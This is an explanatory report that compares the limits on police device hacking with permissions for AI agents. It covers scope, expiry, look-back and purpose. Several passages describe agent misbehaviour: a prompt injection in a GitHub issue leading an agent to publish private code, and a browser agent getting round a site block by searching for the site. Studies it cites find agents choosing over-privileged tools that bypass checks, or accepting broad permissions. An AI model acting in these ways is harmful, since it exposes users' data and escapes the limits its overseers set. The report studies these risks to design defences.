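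American wiretap laws differ on whose consent is needed to intercept a conversation. Federal law generally allows interception if one party agrees. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* lists Texas and New York among the states with the same rule. California, Florida, Illinois, Pennsylvania and several others require everyone's consent. If Ben lets an AI service record his call with Anna, his consent is generally enough when both are in Texas, but Anna must also consent when they are in California.

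The federal rule has an exception for interception intended to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as an invasion of privacy). WilmerHale's *2025 Year in Review* reports that courts disagree about how to apply it. The law firm MoFo explains that people suing Otter.ai, whose software transcribes meetings, argue the exception covers the company's alleged use of their conversations to train its systems.

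California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Cotter explains that the relevant section covers anyone who reads a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. A participant can't eavesdrop on their own conversation, so the dispute is usually about whether the AI company is a third party or only supplies a participant with a tool, like a tape recorder.

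Courts have used two tests to decide whether the company is liable. Under the extension test, it is liable only if it used the content for its own purposes. Under the capability test, it is liable if it could have done so. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge applied the capability test to an AI service that businesses use to handle customer calls. The judge let the claim continue because Google's terms allowed Google to use the data for its own purposes if the business agreed. Another judge reasoned similarly in August 2025 about ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes orders for businesses such as Domino's.

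*AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge also refused to dismiss the wiretap claims against Otter.ai. All three decisions came early in their cases, so they show that such claims can proceed, not that the companies broke the law.

A similar claim about the Messages plugin might fail for old texts. A text that arrived two years ago is probably no longer in transit, so even California's all-party rule may not cover an agent that searches for it. The claim would be stronger against an agent that reads each message as it arrives. The capability test could then count against OpenAI if the content reached its servers, since Proton says training is on by default for Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts.

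Wiretap law may therefore give the least protection to the years of old messages that make the plugin so revealing. German law better fits an agent with access to a whole archive, because it sets stricter conditions for remote search than for source interception.

An all-party rule for stored messages would protect the senders but make the plugin almost unusable, because its user would have to contact everyone who had ever sent them a text. Proton suggests that users consider asking their contacts, but requiring this for every search would hardly be workable. Police hacking can't depend on third parties' consent either, so the law has to protect them by restricting what officers collect and what they do with it. An agent could work under similar restrictions without asking anyone's permission.

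### Agency law, data protection and app permissions

Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf, so it seems a more natural model for an invited agent. Under the American rules that Wu cites, an agent may do what the principal asks for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it, and must be loyal to the principal. Someone you send to collect a parcel may sign for it, but may not use your identity card to open an account.

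Wu would apply this to AI by asking whom the agent was acting for. A company whose agent follows the user's directions would be presumed to share the user's right to enter a site. The company would lose that protection if it used the session for its own purposes. Because American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument, not a legal agent, the duties would fall on the company that provides the program.

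Under this approach, the limits follow from the task, so nobody has to write a list of permitted folders. But a court would normally apply them only after the agent had opened the files. Wu's test also mainly distinguishes acting for the user from acting for the company, whereas an agent under prompt injection is acting for a stranger. And agency law mainly protects the principal, so it offers Anna little protection when Ben's agent follows his instructions and searches her messages.

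Data-protection law gives Anna much more protection. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whether or not they are the company's customers. It requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and to limit the data to what is necessary for those purposes. It exempts what individuals do purely for personal or household reasons, which probably includes Ben searching his own texts, but the exemption doesn't automatically extend to the company that provides the software.

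The GDPR doesn't always require Anna's consent. A company may be able to rely on other grounds, including its legitimate interests where Anna's rights don't outweigh them. The GDPR's principles are also very general. They would require a developer to collect only the necessary messages, but they don't specify how to build a tool that can't collect the rest. The German rules on source interception come closer to a technical specification.

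Mobile app permissions, by contrast, let the operating system block access before it happens, and users are already familiar with them. But they usually cover a resource, such as photos or the microphone, rather than a task, so an app that gets permission for one request can use it for the next. The security company Lookout told Sataua that AI apps' permissions and capabilities had kept growing over the past year, based on its analysis of more than 420 million Android and iOS apps.

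OpenAI adds its own controls to the operating system's. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, some personal accounts can offer an "Always allow" option for supported actions, but not for those that need additional safety review. The permission therefore depends partly on how risky the action is, but it includes no rule against opening messages from the doctor to handle a request about dinner with Anna.

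A warrant describes that kind of limit better than an operating system does, but enforces it less well. For the dinner request, a grant combining the two could name Anna's conversation and the calendar, allow the agent to read but not send, and expire when the agent has found the date.

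## Scope: which systems and data may be reached

A court order can forbid officers from opening the photos on a suspect's phone, or the law can require officers to use software that can't open them. American and English courts have mostly argued about what the order must contain, while German law also regulates the software.

### Describing the target

Particularity is the US constitutional rule that a warrant must specifically describe what the police will search and seize. An address usually provides most of the description needed for a house. A computer is much harder to describe when the police don't know who owns it or where it is.

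Someone broke into a Texas man's email account and used it to get into his bank account. After he secured his email, someone tried to send his money abroad, using an email address that differed from his by one letter. In 2013, the FBI asked Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, for a warrant to secretly install software on the computer behind the fraud. The software could search the computer's storage, work out its location and take photographs with its camera.

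Smith refused the warrant in *In re Warrant to Search a Target Computer at Premises Unknown*. The federal rules generally allowed him to authorise searches only in his own district, and the computer could have been anywhere. He also found that the application lacked particularity, because the FBI had barely explained how it would find the right machine. The computer might be in a public library or an internet café, the fraudster's relatives might use it too, or several people might open the same email account on different devices. Finally, the FBI hadn't met the stricter requirements for secret video surveillance, which applied to its use of the camera.

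In December 2016, an amendment to the rules largely removed the geographical obstacle when suspects hide their location by technical means, but it left courts to decide how specifically a warrant must describe what may be searched or seized.

Smith's worry about other users applies to agents too. A user who grants an agent access to "my laptop" may also expose a partner's open email account and an employer's files, even though the grant sounds specific.

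The English High Court dealt with a broader kind of vagueness in 2021. In British law, device hacking is a form of "equipment interference". Under section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister could authorise the intelligence agencies to interfere with property specified in a warrant. The court had to decide whether a warrant could specify a whole class of property and leave officials to work out which devices belonged to it. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the agencies, had accepted this within limits in 2016, but the campaign group Privacy International challenged that decision and won.

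The High Court held that section 5 doesn't permit general warrants. It relied on cases from the 1760s, in which English judges condemned warrants that let the king's messengers decide whom to arrest and whose papers to take. The warrant itself must specify which property, or whose property, officials may interfere with. A warrant could therefore cover many phones if it identified them, but a warrant for the phones of "anyone involved in smuggling" would leave officials to decide who was involved.

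The ruling has a limited effect on hacking today, because the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs most of it. That Act expressly allows a warrant against a group of people who share a purpose or activity, as well as bulk warrants aimed overseas. But the court's objection to discretion also applies to agents. A user who tells an agent to check "anything relevant" leaves the choice of files to the agent, much as a general warrant left it to the messenger.

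### A tool that can collect only messages

Section 100a(5) of the German Code of Criminal Procedure sets out the technical guarantee required for source interception. Its wording, which the BVerfG reproduces in its 2025 ruling, concerns what the tool *can* record, not just what officers *may* record. A tool that copies everything is therefore unlawful for source interception, even if officers ignore the rest.

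The same statute restricts whose devices the police may enter. They may target the suspect, anyone they have factual grounds to believe receives or passes on the suspect's messages, and anyone whose phone line or device they have grounds to believe the suspect uses.

A technical limit still allows broad access if the category it enforces is broad, as "communications" is. Kemper (2026) explains in *Trojaner I* that the court now extends the secrecy of telecommunications to web browsing, uploads, downloads and exchanges with cloud services. According to heise online's *Constitutional Court*, the judges said source interception gives access to the "entire raw data stream". A tool that complied with the statute might therefore be unable to open a photo in the phone's album but still capture the same photo while the phone was backing it up to the cloud.

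The German privacy group Digitalcourage argued that it is technically impossible to limit source interception software to ongoing communications, according to heise online. It made the argument in a 2019 constitutional complaint against the police law of North Rhine-Westphalia, which allows source interception to prevent terrorism and other serious dangers. The argument has some force, because a program that can read messages inside another app often has enough control over the phone to read much else. The limit may therefore consist only of functions that the developer left out.

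The complaint failed in June 2025, in the decision known as Trojaner I. Kemper reports that the court found part of it inadmissible and the rest unfounded. The court had already answered the technical objection in a 2016 ruling on the powers of the federal criminal police. It said that a tool's ability to meet the limit affects how the police may apply the law, not whether the law is valid. If no tool can meet the limit, the police may not use the power until one can.

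This is a reasonable answer about the statute, but it protects a suspect only if someone competent inspects the tool. In Trojaner I, the court did move closer to the critics on another point. It used to treat properly limited source interception like an ordinary wiretap, but now also tests it against the IT-system right, because the police have to break into the device whatever they collect afterwards. Kemper concludes that source interception is better understood as a restricted remote search.

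When only an order limits which data the police can reach, they can copy data it doesn't cover, as happened in an Israeli murder case. After two brothers were shot dead in April 2021, the police obtained an order to tap one suspect's computer communications. The Times of Israel's *In 1st, prosecutors pull court evidence* reports that the police also copied data stored on the computer, which the order didn't allow. They used that data to obtain a second order, which led to evidence that prosecutors presented in court. Prosecutors later withdrew the unlawfully obtained evidence but kept the charges because they thought the remaining evidence was strong enough.

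Prosecutors found the problem while reviewing 27 cases in which police had intruded into devices to intercept communications. They said that investigators had collected more than wiretapping rules allow in other cases too, but that this was the first in which anyone had used the excess as evidence. Excess material is much easier to miss when it is never used in court. A tool that met the German standard could not have copied the stored files.

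### Access granted and access needed

Most agents are closer to the Israeli tool than to the German ideal. Pirch and colleagues found that fine-grained permission control is still uncommon in agents, even though a weather feature, for example, does not need to read private emails.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of an assistant with more access than its task requires. The coding assistant is connected to GitHub, where programmers keep their code in projects called repositories. The user logs it in with an older type of access token that carries a broad permission called "repo", which gives it about 40 tools, including 16 for writing, in all of the user's repositories. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

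The user in their illustration has 50 repositories. Counting each tool in each repository as one unit of access gives a rough ratio:

| Grant | Tools | Repositories | Units of access | Ratio to need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the task needs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 to 1 |
| Read-only access to one repository | about 24 | 1 | about 24 | 12 to 1 |
| Older token with "repo" | about 40 | 50 | about 2,000 | 1,000 to 1 |

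The count is crude because some tools don't act on a single repository, and because it treats reading an issue the same as rewriting code. Weighting by danger would make the older token look worse, since about 800 of its units allow writing, which the task doesn't require.

GitHub already offers the narrower token. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. Few people will create a new token for every request, so they keep the broad one.

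### Task-scoped permissions

Task-scoped permissions are meant to automate that choice. In the design that Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested, the process works like this:

1. An employee describes a task, such as sending a customer a renewal proposal.
2. A fixed ceiling rules out permissions that the employee's department never needs.
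3. A separate AI model, the classifier, reads the description and predicts which permissions the task requires. It must be more confident to grant a dangerous permission than a mild one.
4. Fixed rules remove certain dangerous combinations.
5. The agent receives credentials only for what is left.

The classifier sets the agent's access before the agent opens any web page or email, and the agent can't influence that decision. A malicious page therefore can't cause the classifier to grant more access, but an attacker who can influence the task description still can.

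Noyan used 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, 500 to train the classifier and 100 to test it. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Each permission counted for one to three points depending on how dangerous it was, so an agent with all 15 had 31 points of access.

The department ceiling alone removed 27.9% of those points. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, which left the average task with about 5 points instead of 31. The rules against combinations removed no more points, because the classifier never let a forbidden combination through.

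The 84.4% figure makes the result sound better than it is, because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the full system, 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had committed in advance to a standard for real deployment, which required that fewer than 10% of tasks lose a needed permission and that at least 90% of the permissions granted, averaged across the 15 types, be correct. No version of the classifier met both conditions.

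Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, in the same role, and it erred towards granting too much. It withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, against 21% for the specialised classifier at the same settings, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, against 23%. Workers will complain straight away about a missing permission, while an unnecessary one may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, so managers will probably be tempted to loosen the settings.

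One problem is that the permissions are too coarse. Noyan's list had a single permission for reading a database, whether it held product names or salaries, and that permission accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting limits at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs one, what the agent may do with the tool and what it may act on, how much data comes back, and how much authority the agent may pass to a helper. In the earlier request about dinner with Anna, granting permission only for Messages limits the tools, restricting the search to Anna's conversation limits what the tool may act on, and returning only the date limits the data.

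Follow-up requests are another difficulty. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue and then asks for a summary of it. The system could wipe the agent's memory and predict the permissions again, which is safe but loses useful context. If it keeps the memory, it has to set new permissions while text from strangers is already in the agent's input.

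### Agents that choose too much power

Enforcement limits what an agent may do, but the agent still chooses among the tools it has. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested those choices in 544 simulated scenarios. Each offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager and could either use the normal personnel system or bypass checks by writing directly to the company's database.

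The researchers made the ordinary tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Models chose over-privileged tools much more often after failures. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after a single failure in 13 and after two failures in 35. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce these choices. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

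In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and found rates of over-privileged tool selection from 1.5% to 63.4%. They then labelled each tool with its level of power and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels lowered the rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. The agent would try each ordinary tool once, then use a powerful one, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked.

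Labels helped more when combined with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues still recommend labels only as a supplement to enforcement.

The tests are somewhat artificial. All the errors were temporary, whereas an office worker whose usual system had failed three times might reasonably ask an administrator for help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the rerun partly because it tended to stop and report the errors, and it completed only 19.9% of scenarios without extra instructions. Developers have since released newer models. But the findings are a good reason not to leave scope to the agent's judgement.

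An agent can also widen its own access by accepting a permission request on the screen. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested three screen-operating agents on tasks that required a choice among narrow access, broad access and refusal. When the page highlighted and preselected the broad option, the agents still finished 98–100% of the tasks, but they chose the narrow option only 12% to 40% of the time, with GPT-6 Luna, a recent commercial model from OpenAI, at 40%. Nobody had attacked these agents, and websites often design consent screens this way.

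The researchers raised the figure to 96–100% by adding a second model that received the options as plain text, without the page. A task-scoped system could avoid the problem by not letting the agent answer permission requests.

### Why clicks are hard to restrict

If an agent has a tool called "delete email", a developer can block that tool. But an agent that operates a screen has only general actions, such as clicking and typing. The same click might open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. A rule that allows clicks at some coordinates and forbids them at others would not work, because the page changes.

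Blocking a destination is also unreliable if the block covers only one action, such as direct navigation. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, considered an attack that sends an agent to Hacker News, a discussion site, to steal the user's email address. When they stopped a browser agent from navigating to the site directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result.

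One proposed solution is to check the messages that the browser sends to websites. When someone adds a login key to a GitLab account, the browser sends a request to a particular address, whichever buttons the person clicked. A rule can block that request without interpreting the screen. Websites would publish a list of such requests and what they mean, and a language model would choose the rules that fit the user's task. In tests, the best models chose correctly more than 94% of the time. The checks made browsing 7.25–15% slower.

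This works only if websites cooperate, and only inside the browser. Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can't open local files or change the browser's settings, which isn't true of an agent that controls a whole Mac. Controlling requests also does little to limit what the agent sees. If it is allowed to load the inbox to find Anna's email, its screenshot may include the subject line of an email from the user's doctor.

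A separate workspace can partly address this. *TClone* (2026) describes a system that copies the user's running desktop for the agent and gives the copy access only to the resources the task needs. An agent editing a document would have no access to passwords or unrelated folders, whatever it clicked. The system bases its limits on recordings of people using each app, but agents also run scripts that people don't, so the recordings don't cover all the access agents legitimately need. Installing software is harder to limit because it can require access to much of the computer, so the system leaves such tasks to separate rules.

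### When harmless permissions combine

Even a narrow list of permissions can be dangerous if it combines permissions that look safe individually. In 2025, security researchers reported an attack on GitHub in which a stranger could hide instructions in an issue posted to a public repository. An agent that read the issue could then open its user's private repositories and publish what it found. Reading public issues, reading private code and posting publicly are all ordinary tasks for a coding assistant. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta".

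Noyan's rules against combinations target this problem. One of them removes web access from an agent that can also read uploaded files. Noyan applied the rules to the department ceilings alone to see what they would do if the classifier failed. They removed 11.5–13.6% of the weighted access in three departments but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Almost all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, but the rule applied because the ceiling included both. Noyan suggests waiting until the agent has used one permission and then blocking the other, but hasn't tested this.

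Revoking a permission may not remove the danger, because the agent can retain what it read. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa therefore propose keeping a record of everything the agent has had access to since its session began. If it has read both a stranger's text and private code, it can't post publicly for the rest of the session, even after it has lost access to the code. This restriction would also stop a user who wants to move private code into a public project, unless the owner approved an exception. The proposal is so far a design with a simulated example, and it depends on correctly labelling which tools handle private data or can send it out.

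Permissions can also combine across agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the power to approve another agent's access to it. An agent can also influence another by writing to a file that the other reads. Parisel proposes mapping these connections and treating the permissions of every agent that a given agent can significantly influence as part of that agent's own reach. The method is theoretical, and it is deliberately cautious, so it will flag some connections that nobody could exploit. But it would also flag an agent that can edit only a shared calendar, if another agent reads that calendar and can access all the user's messages.

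## Duration: how long access lasts and how far back it reaches

Suppose a court lets the police access a suspect's phone during March. They stop on 31 March, but by then they have copied messages from 2019, and their software is still on the phone in May. They have kept to the limit on how long access may last. Whether they could copy the old messages depends on a separate limit on the age of the data, and whether they could leave the software behind depends on a third limit, which covers what they must undo when they finish. Similarly, an AI agent's permission could expire on time after giving it access to ten years of email.

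### How long access may last

Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, a judge may authorise a wiretap for only as long as its objective requires, and never for more than 30 days at a time. The 30 days start when officers begin listening or ten days after the order, whichever comes first, so officers can't hold an unused order in reserve. To continue, they must apply again and report what they have obtained so far, or explain why they have obtained nothing. The judge must then find probable cause again.

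Section 100e of the German Code of Criminal Procedure allows source interception for up to three months per order. It limits remote search to one month, and a chamber of the regional court must order it, as a University of Würzburg (2025) handout explains.

French law calls device hacking "data capture." Since June 2019, it has been under the same rules as hidden microphones and cameras, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Présentation des dispositions de procédure pénale de la loi n°2019-222* (2019). The time limits, which French Business Law's *Article 706-95-16* reproduces, depend on whether the police are still running their own inquiry or an investigating judge has taken over the case.

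| Power | Maximum period | Renewal | Overall cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretap | 30 days, or until the objective is reached | Up to 30 days each time, on a new application and fresh findings | None |
| German source interception | 3 months | Up to 3 months each time, if the conditions still hold in light of the results | None |
| German remote search | 1 month | Up to 1 month each time, on the same test; a higher court decides after 6 months in total | None |
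| French data capture, police inquiry | 1 month | Once | 2 months |
| French data capture, investigating judge | 4 months | Repeatedly, under the same conditions | 2 years |

American police would need 13 orders to listen for a full year. German police would need 12 for a remote search but 4 for source interception, and a French investigating judge would need 3. Only France sets a date after which no judge can extend the surveillance.

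### Why one showing of cause isn't enough

The American rules owe much to *Berger v. New York*, a bribery case the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1967. A bar owner had complained that officials raided his business because he wouldn't pay a bribe for a liquor licence. Under a New York statute, a judge let investigators put a recording device in a lawyer's office for 60 days. Investigators used leads from the recordings to get a second 60-day order, for another man's office. After about two weeks of listening, they uncovered a conspiracy over licences for two clubs, and Berger was convicted as a go-between.

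The Court struck the statute down, and three of its objections concerned time. Police with an ordinary search warrant enter once, look for what the warrant describes and leave, and they need a new warrant to return. The Court called two months of day-and-night listening by microphone the equivalent of "a series of intrusions, searches, and seizures" on a single showing of probable cause. The evidence that justified listening on the first day might have little bearing on the fiftieth, and the device would record everyone who walked into the office.

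The statute also let a judge extend the order without current evidence, merely because an extension was "in the public interest". Once investigators had the conversation they wanted, the statute left them to decide whether to stop listening.

The ruling doesn't establish that 60 days is always too long, because the Court considered the time limits together with the statute's failure to make investigators identify a particular crime or describe the conversations they were after. But the federal wiretap law that Congress passed the following year addressed each of the three objections about time. It set a shorter period, required fresh findings for each extension, and made investigators stop once they reached their objective.

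### The Akron ruling

A cell-site simulator imitates a phone mast, so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identifying numbers. In June 2026, federal agents asked a magistrate judge in Ohio for permission to run one 24 hours a day for up to 30 days. They knew who their suspect was but not which phone the suspect was using. They planned to collect the numbers of all phones near five places in Akron where they expected to find the suspect, then look for a number that appeared at all five.

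The judge refused the warrant in a decision that became public in July, even though the agents had promised to delete irrelevant data afterwards. This Week in Security's *U.S. judge denied feds a month-long warrant to snoop on the phones* (2026) reports that the places were close to a university, a hospital, shops and restaurants, and that the agents hadn't estimated how many people they would catch. The judge thought the warrant would give the agents "unbridled discretion to examine the movements of private citizens" for a month. Techdirt's *Court Shuts Down Federal Officers Who Wanted To Run A Stingray Device* (2026) quotes a comparison the judge took from an earlier case, which likened such a warrant to one for searching a whole apartment building for up to 30 days when the evidence is in one flat.

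A thirty-day period can be acceptable. In December 2020, a magistrate judge at the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted one for a cell-site simulator, but the police were looking for one specified phone that they associated with a fugitive. Orders that make a phone company disclose a suspect's location around the clock also typically last thirty days, according to *In re Search Warrant Application for Location Information*, which refused one. The Akron request, by contrast, would have affected thousands of strangers over that long a period.

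A short time window doesn't justify a broad search either. In August 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi held that warrants for "tower dumps" are always unconstitutional. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) explains that such a warrant makes a phone company hand over records of every phone that connected to a tower during a specified window. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but if it is right, shortening the window can't fix the problem. By the same reasoning, a ten-minute limit wouldn't fix the problem of giving an agent access to a whole laptop.

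### How old the data may be

An ordinary wiretap needs no rule about old data because it captures calls and messages only as they happen. Source interception uses a program on the phone that can also read messages already stored there, so German lawmakers had to decide how far back it may go.

Under the statutory text that the BVerfG reproduces, access reaches back only to the date of the order. If a court issues the order on 1 March and the police install their software on 20 March, they may take the stored messages from those 19 days but none from before 1 March. This limits the police to what a wiretap would have given them if it had started at once and the messages hadn't been encrypted.

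A rule based on when a message was sent is easy for software to check, but the date can be misleading because email replies often quote the whole earlier exchange. A filter that looks only at the date would let through a reply from March even if it quoted a year of older correspondence.

Remote search has no limit on how far back it can reach, so the police may copy a ten-year-old photo on the first day. German law makes them go back to court every month, but more frequent renewal is a weak substitute for a look-back limit, since copying an archive may take only a few hours.

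### What must be undone

The German duty to reverse changes to the device automatically, as far as technically possible, applies to both remote search and source interception. Without it, a leftover program or a security setting that the police switched off could let somebody else in long after the investigation. Because the reversal is automatic, it doesn't depend on an officer remembering to do it. The words "as far as technically possible" weaken the duty, though. If the police lose contact with a phone, they may be unable to remove anything unless the tool has its own expiry date.

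The duty covers the device but not the copies the police have taken from it. The German statute requires these copies to be protected against tampering, unauthorised deletion and unauthorised access. American law goes further and requires investigators to keep wiretap recordings for ten years under a judge's seal, with good reason, since a defendant may want to challenge them. But this means that ending access and deleting data are separate duties, and the police may still hold a copy of a suspect's messages after the phone is clean again.

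### Agent permissions that don't end

Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's Muse agent sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that within a day a stranger came to his house late at night. Muse had agreed to a pickup, given out his home address and told the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" Robb had expected Muse to check with him, but he learned that it could share the address because he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile.

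An expiry date might not have helped Robb, because everything went wrong so quickly. He needed a limit on what Muse could do. But if the sale had gone smoothly, he could easily have forgotten the permission, and it would still have applied to something he sold two years later. New York's statute had the same defect in 1967, because it didn't require investigators to stop listening once they had what they wanted.

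Access tokens can make a permission look shorter than it is. Many online services issue access tokens that expire within an hour or so, along with a refresh token that the program can exchange for a new access token without asking the user. The short lifetime limits the damage if a thief gets the access token, but the agent's own access may continue for months or until someone revokes it.

The American wiretap rule would suit an agent better. Under a similar rule, the agent's permission would end when the task does or at a fixed deadline, whichever comes first. The deadline is necessary because an agent can crash, get stuck or wrongly decide that it has more to do. The period should start when the user grants the permission, even if the agent doesn't use it, so that the permission can't be saved indefinitely for later use, just as a wiretap order can't be.

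Always-on assistants, such as Muse and OpenAI's "dots", are harder to fit into this scheme because they can act when the user isn't looking and some of their jobs have no final step. Keeping an eye on an inbox, unlike watching for a delivery, has no natural end. A deadline is the only time limit available for such a job, and when it comes up for renewal, the user can decide whether the job is still worth the access.

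### Expiry and look-back in numbers

Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card account can read all its past transactions in about a second or less. At that speed, a one-hour permission gives as much access to past records as a permanent one. Agents therefore need a look-back limit even more than police software does.

Consider a user who receives 40 messages a day and has kept five years of them, or 73,000 messages. A rough measure of exposure is the number of messages the agent can reach multiplied by the number of days it can reach them:

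| Grant | Messages in reach | Days | Message-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive, no expiry, over one year | 73,000 | 365 | 26,645,000 |
| Whole archive, expires after a day | 73,000 | 1 | 73,000 |
| Last 30 days only, no expiry, over one year | 1,200 | 365 | 438,000 |
| Last 30 days only, expires after a day | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |

For simplicity, the first row ignores new messages. Expiry alone cuts exposure by a factor of 365, the look-back limit alone by about 61, and the two together by about 22,000.

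Expiry seems much more effective by this measure, but it mainly reduces the chance that something goes wrong while the agent has access. If a malicious email arrives on the one day the permission is active, the attacker can still reach all 73,000 messages with expiry alone, compared with 1,200 under the look-back limit. A user mostly worried about one disastrous leak should care more about the look-back limit.

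The German cut-off date wouldn't work for most requests. An agent that could read only messages sent after the user gave it permission couldn't look up a dinner that Anna arranged last week, and people often want an assistant because they can't find something old. The period has to depend on the task, perhaps a month for the dinner and the whole of last year for a tax return. The agent could ask for more if it finds nothing. The German date suits an assistant that only watches for new messages, because it doesn't need old ones.

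### Memory and leftovers

An agent that remembers what it reads can get around both limits. The agent in the third row of the table can see only the last 30 days of messages, but over a year about 15,800 different messages pass through that window. If the agent keeps notes on all of them, by the end of the year it has built the kind of archive that the look-back limit was supposed to keep from it.

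Withdrawing access doesn't erase such notes. According to Grantham-Philips, users can turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received. OpenAI lets users request deletion, and Meta lets Muse's users delete their message history and other information. Both companies leave deletion to the user. The German duty to reverse changes wouldn't fill this gap, because it doesn't cover copied data.

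An agent shouldn't have to reverse every change it makes, since the user wants an edited spreadsheet to stay edited. A duty to reverse makes sense for changes the agent made in order to do the work, such as a copied login cookie, a temporary file or a permission switched on for the task. The operating system or the program that runs the agent should undo these changes, because an agent that has crashed or come under a stranger's control can't be relied on to undo them.

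The limits on what an agent remembers should probably be stricter than the limits on keeping police evidence, because a defendant may need the evidence but wouldn't need the agent's notes on last week's dinner. The program could keep what the user asked it to remember, such as Anna's allergy to nuts, and delete the rest when the task ends. This would make the agent somewhat less useful, because assistants feel helpful partly because they remember details that users mentioned only once and didn't ask them to keep.

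### The cost of renewal

When permissions expire often, users have to deal with many renewal requests. A user with ten connected accounts would see 120 a year if each permission lasted a month, and 520 if each lasted a week. A new request for each of 20 daily tasks would mean 7,300 a year, and most people would start approving requests without reading them well before they had seen that many. An expired permission can also do harm by stopping something the user relies on, such as an agent watching for a cancelled hospital appointment.

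Police renewals are deliberately demanding. Officers have to show a judge what they have found and why they need more time. A box that reads "Continue access?" interrupts the user without giving them that information, and it isn't much better than New York's "public interest" test. A useful request would list what the agent had opened since the last renewal and which permissions it hadn't used.

Many unused permissions could lapse without a renewal request. Android already resets sensitive permissions for apps that nobody has used for a few months. The user gets a notification but doesn't have to do anything. If six of the ten accounts sat idle, monthly expiry would produce about 48 renewal requests a year instead of 120. Always-on assistants use their permissions constantly, so they would still need a fixed deadline.

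An overall cap on how long access lasts, like the French one, seems unnecessary for agents. The French cap protects suspects from an authority that can always find a reason to continue, whereas a user who no longer wants an agent can refuse to renew its access. People who write to that user can't refuse, so a limit on how far back the agent can read protects them more than repeated renewal requests do.

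## Purpose: what justifies access and what the data may be used for

An AI agent's maker could train a model on a user's bank statements even if the agent was allowed to read only last month's statements, and only for an hour. Limits on scope and duration don't cover why the agent needs the data or what happens to it afterwards. German law on device hacking covers both. The police may hack a device only if the crime is serious enough and there is no easier way to investigate it, and they need a new justification before they use the results for something else.

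### Which crimes are serious enough

German law allows more intrusive investigative methods only for more serious offences. The BVerfG described these levels in Trojaner II, its ruling of 24 June 2025. Police may use some methods for any offence, but tracking a suspect by GPS requires an offence of considerable significance. A wiretap requires a serious offence, and bugging a home requires an especially serious one.

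In 2017, the legislature required the same level of justification for source interception as for a wiretap, because it saw source interception as a wiretap for encrypted messages. The court raised the requirement to the highest level, citing the amount and variety of the data, the secrecy and length of the surveillance, and the other people whose messages the police collect. Hacking also defeats the encryption that people use to protect themselves, can damage the device, and gives the police a reason to keep quiet about security flaws that endanger everyone.

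To decide whether an offence is especially serious, the court looks mainly at the maximum prison sentence.

| Maximum sentence | Especially serious? | An offence with this maximum |
|---|---|---|
| More than five years | Always | Robbery |
| Five years | Only if the interest it harms, the way people commit it and its consequences justify this | Simple theft |
| Three years or less, or a fine | Never | Distributing a banned organisation's propaganda |

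Five years is a natural dividing line because German offences with a higher maximum go straight to ten years or more.

The court struck out source interception for the offences under review that carry sentences of three years or less, which include supporting a criminal organisation and some forms of incitement to hatred. The ruling doesn't stop the police from using an ordinary wiretap for these offences. The court didn't examine the five-year offences on the list because the complainants hadn't challenged them individually, so some of those may still be struck down. Even for a listed offence, the particular case must also be grave.

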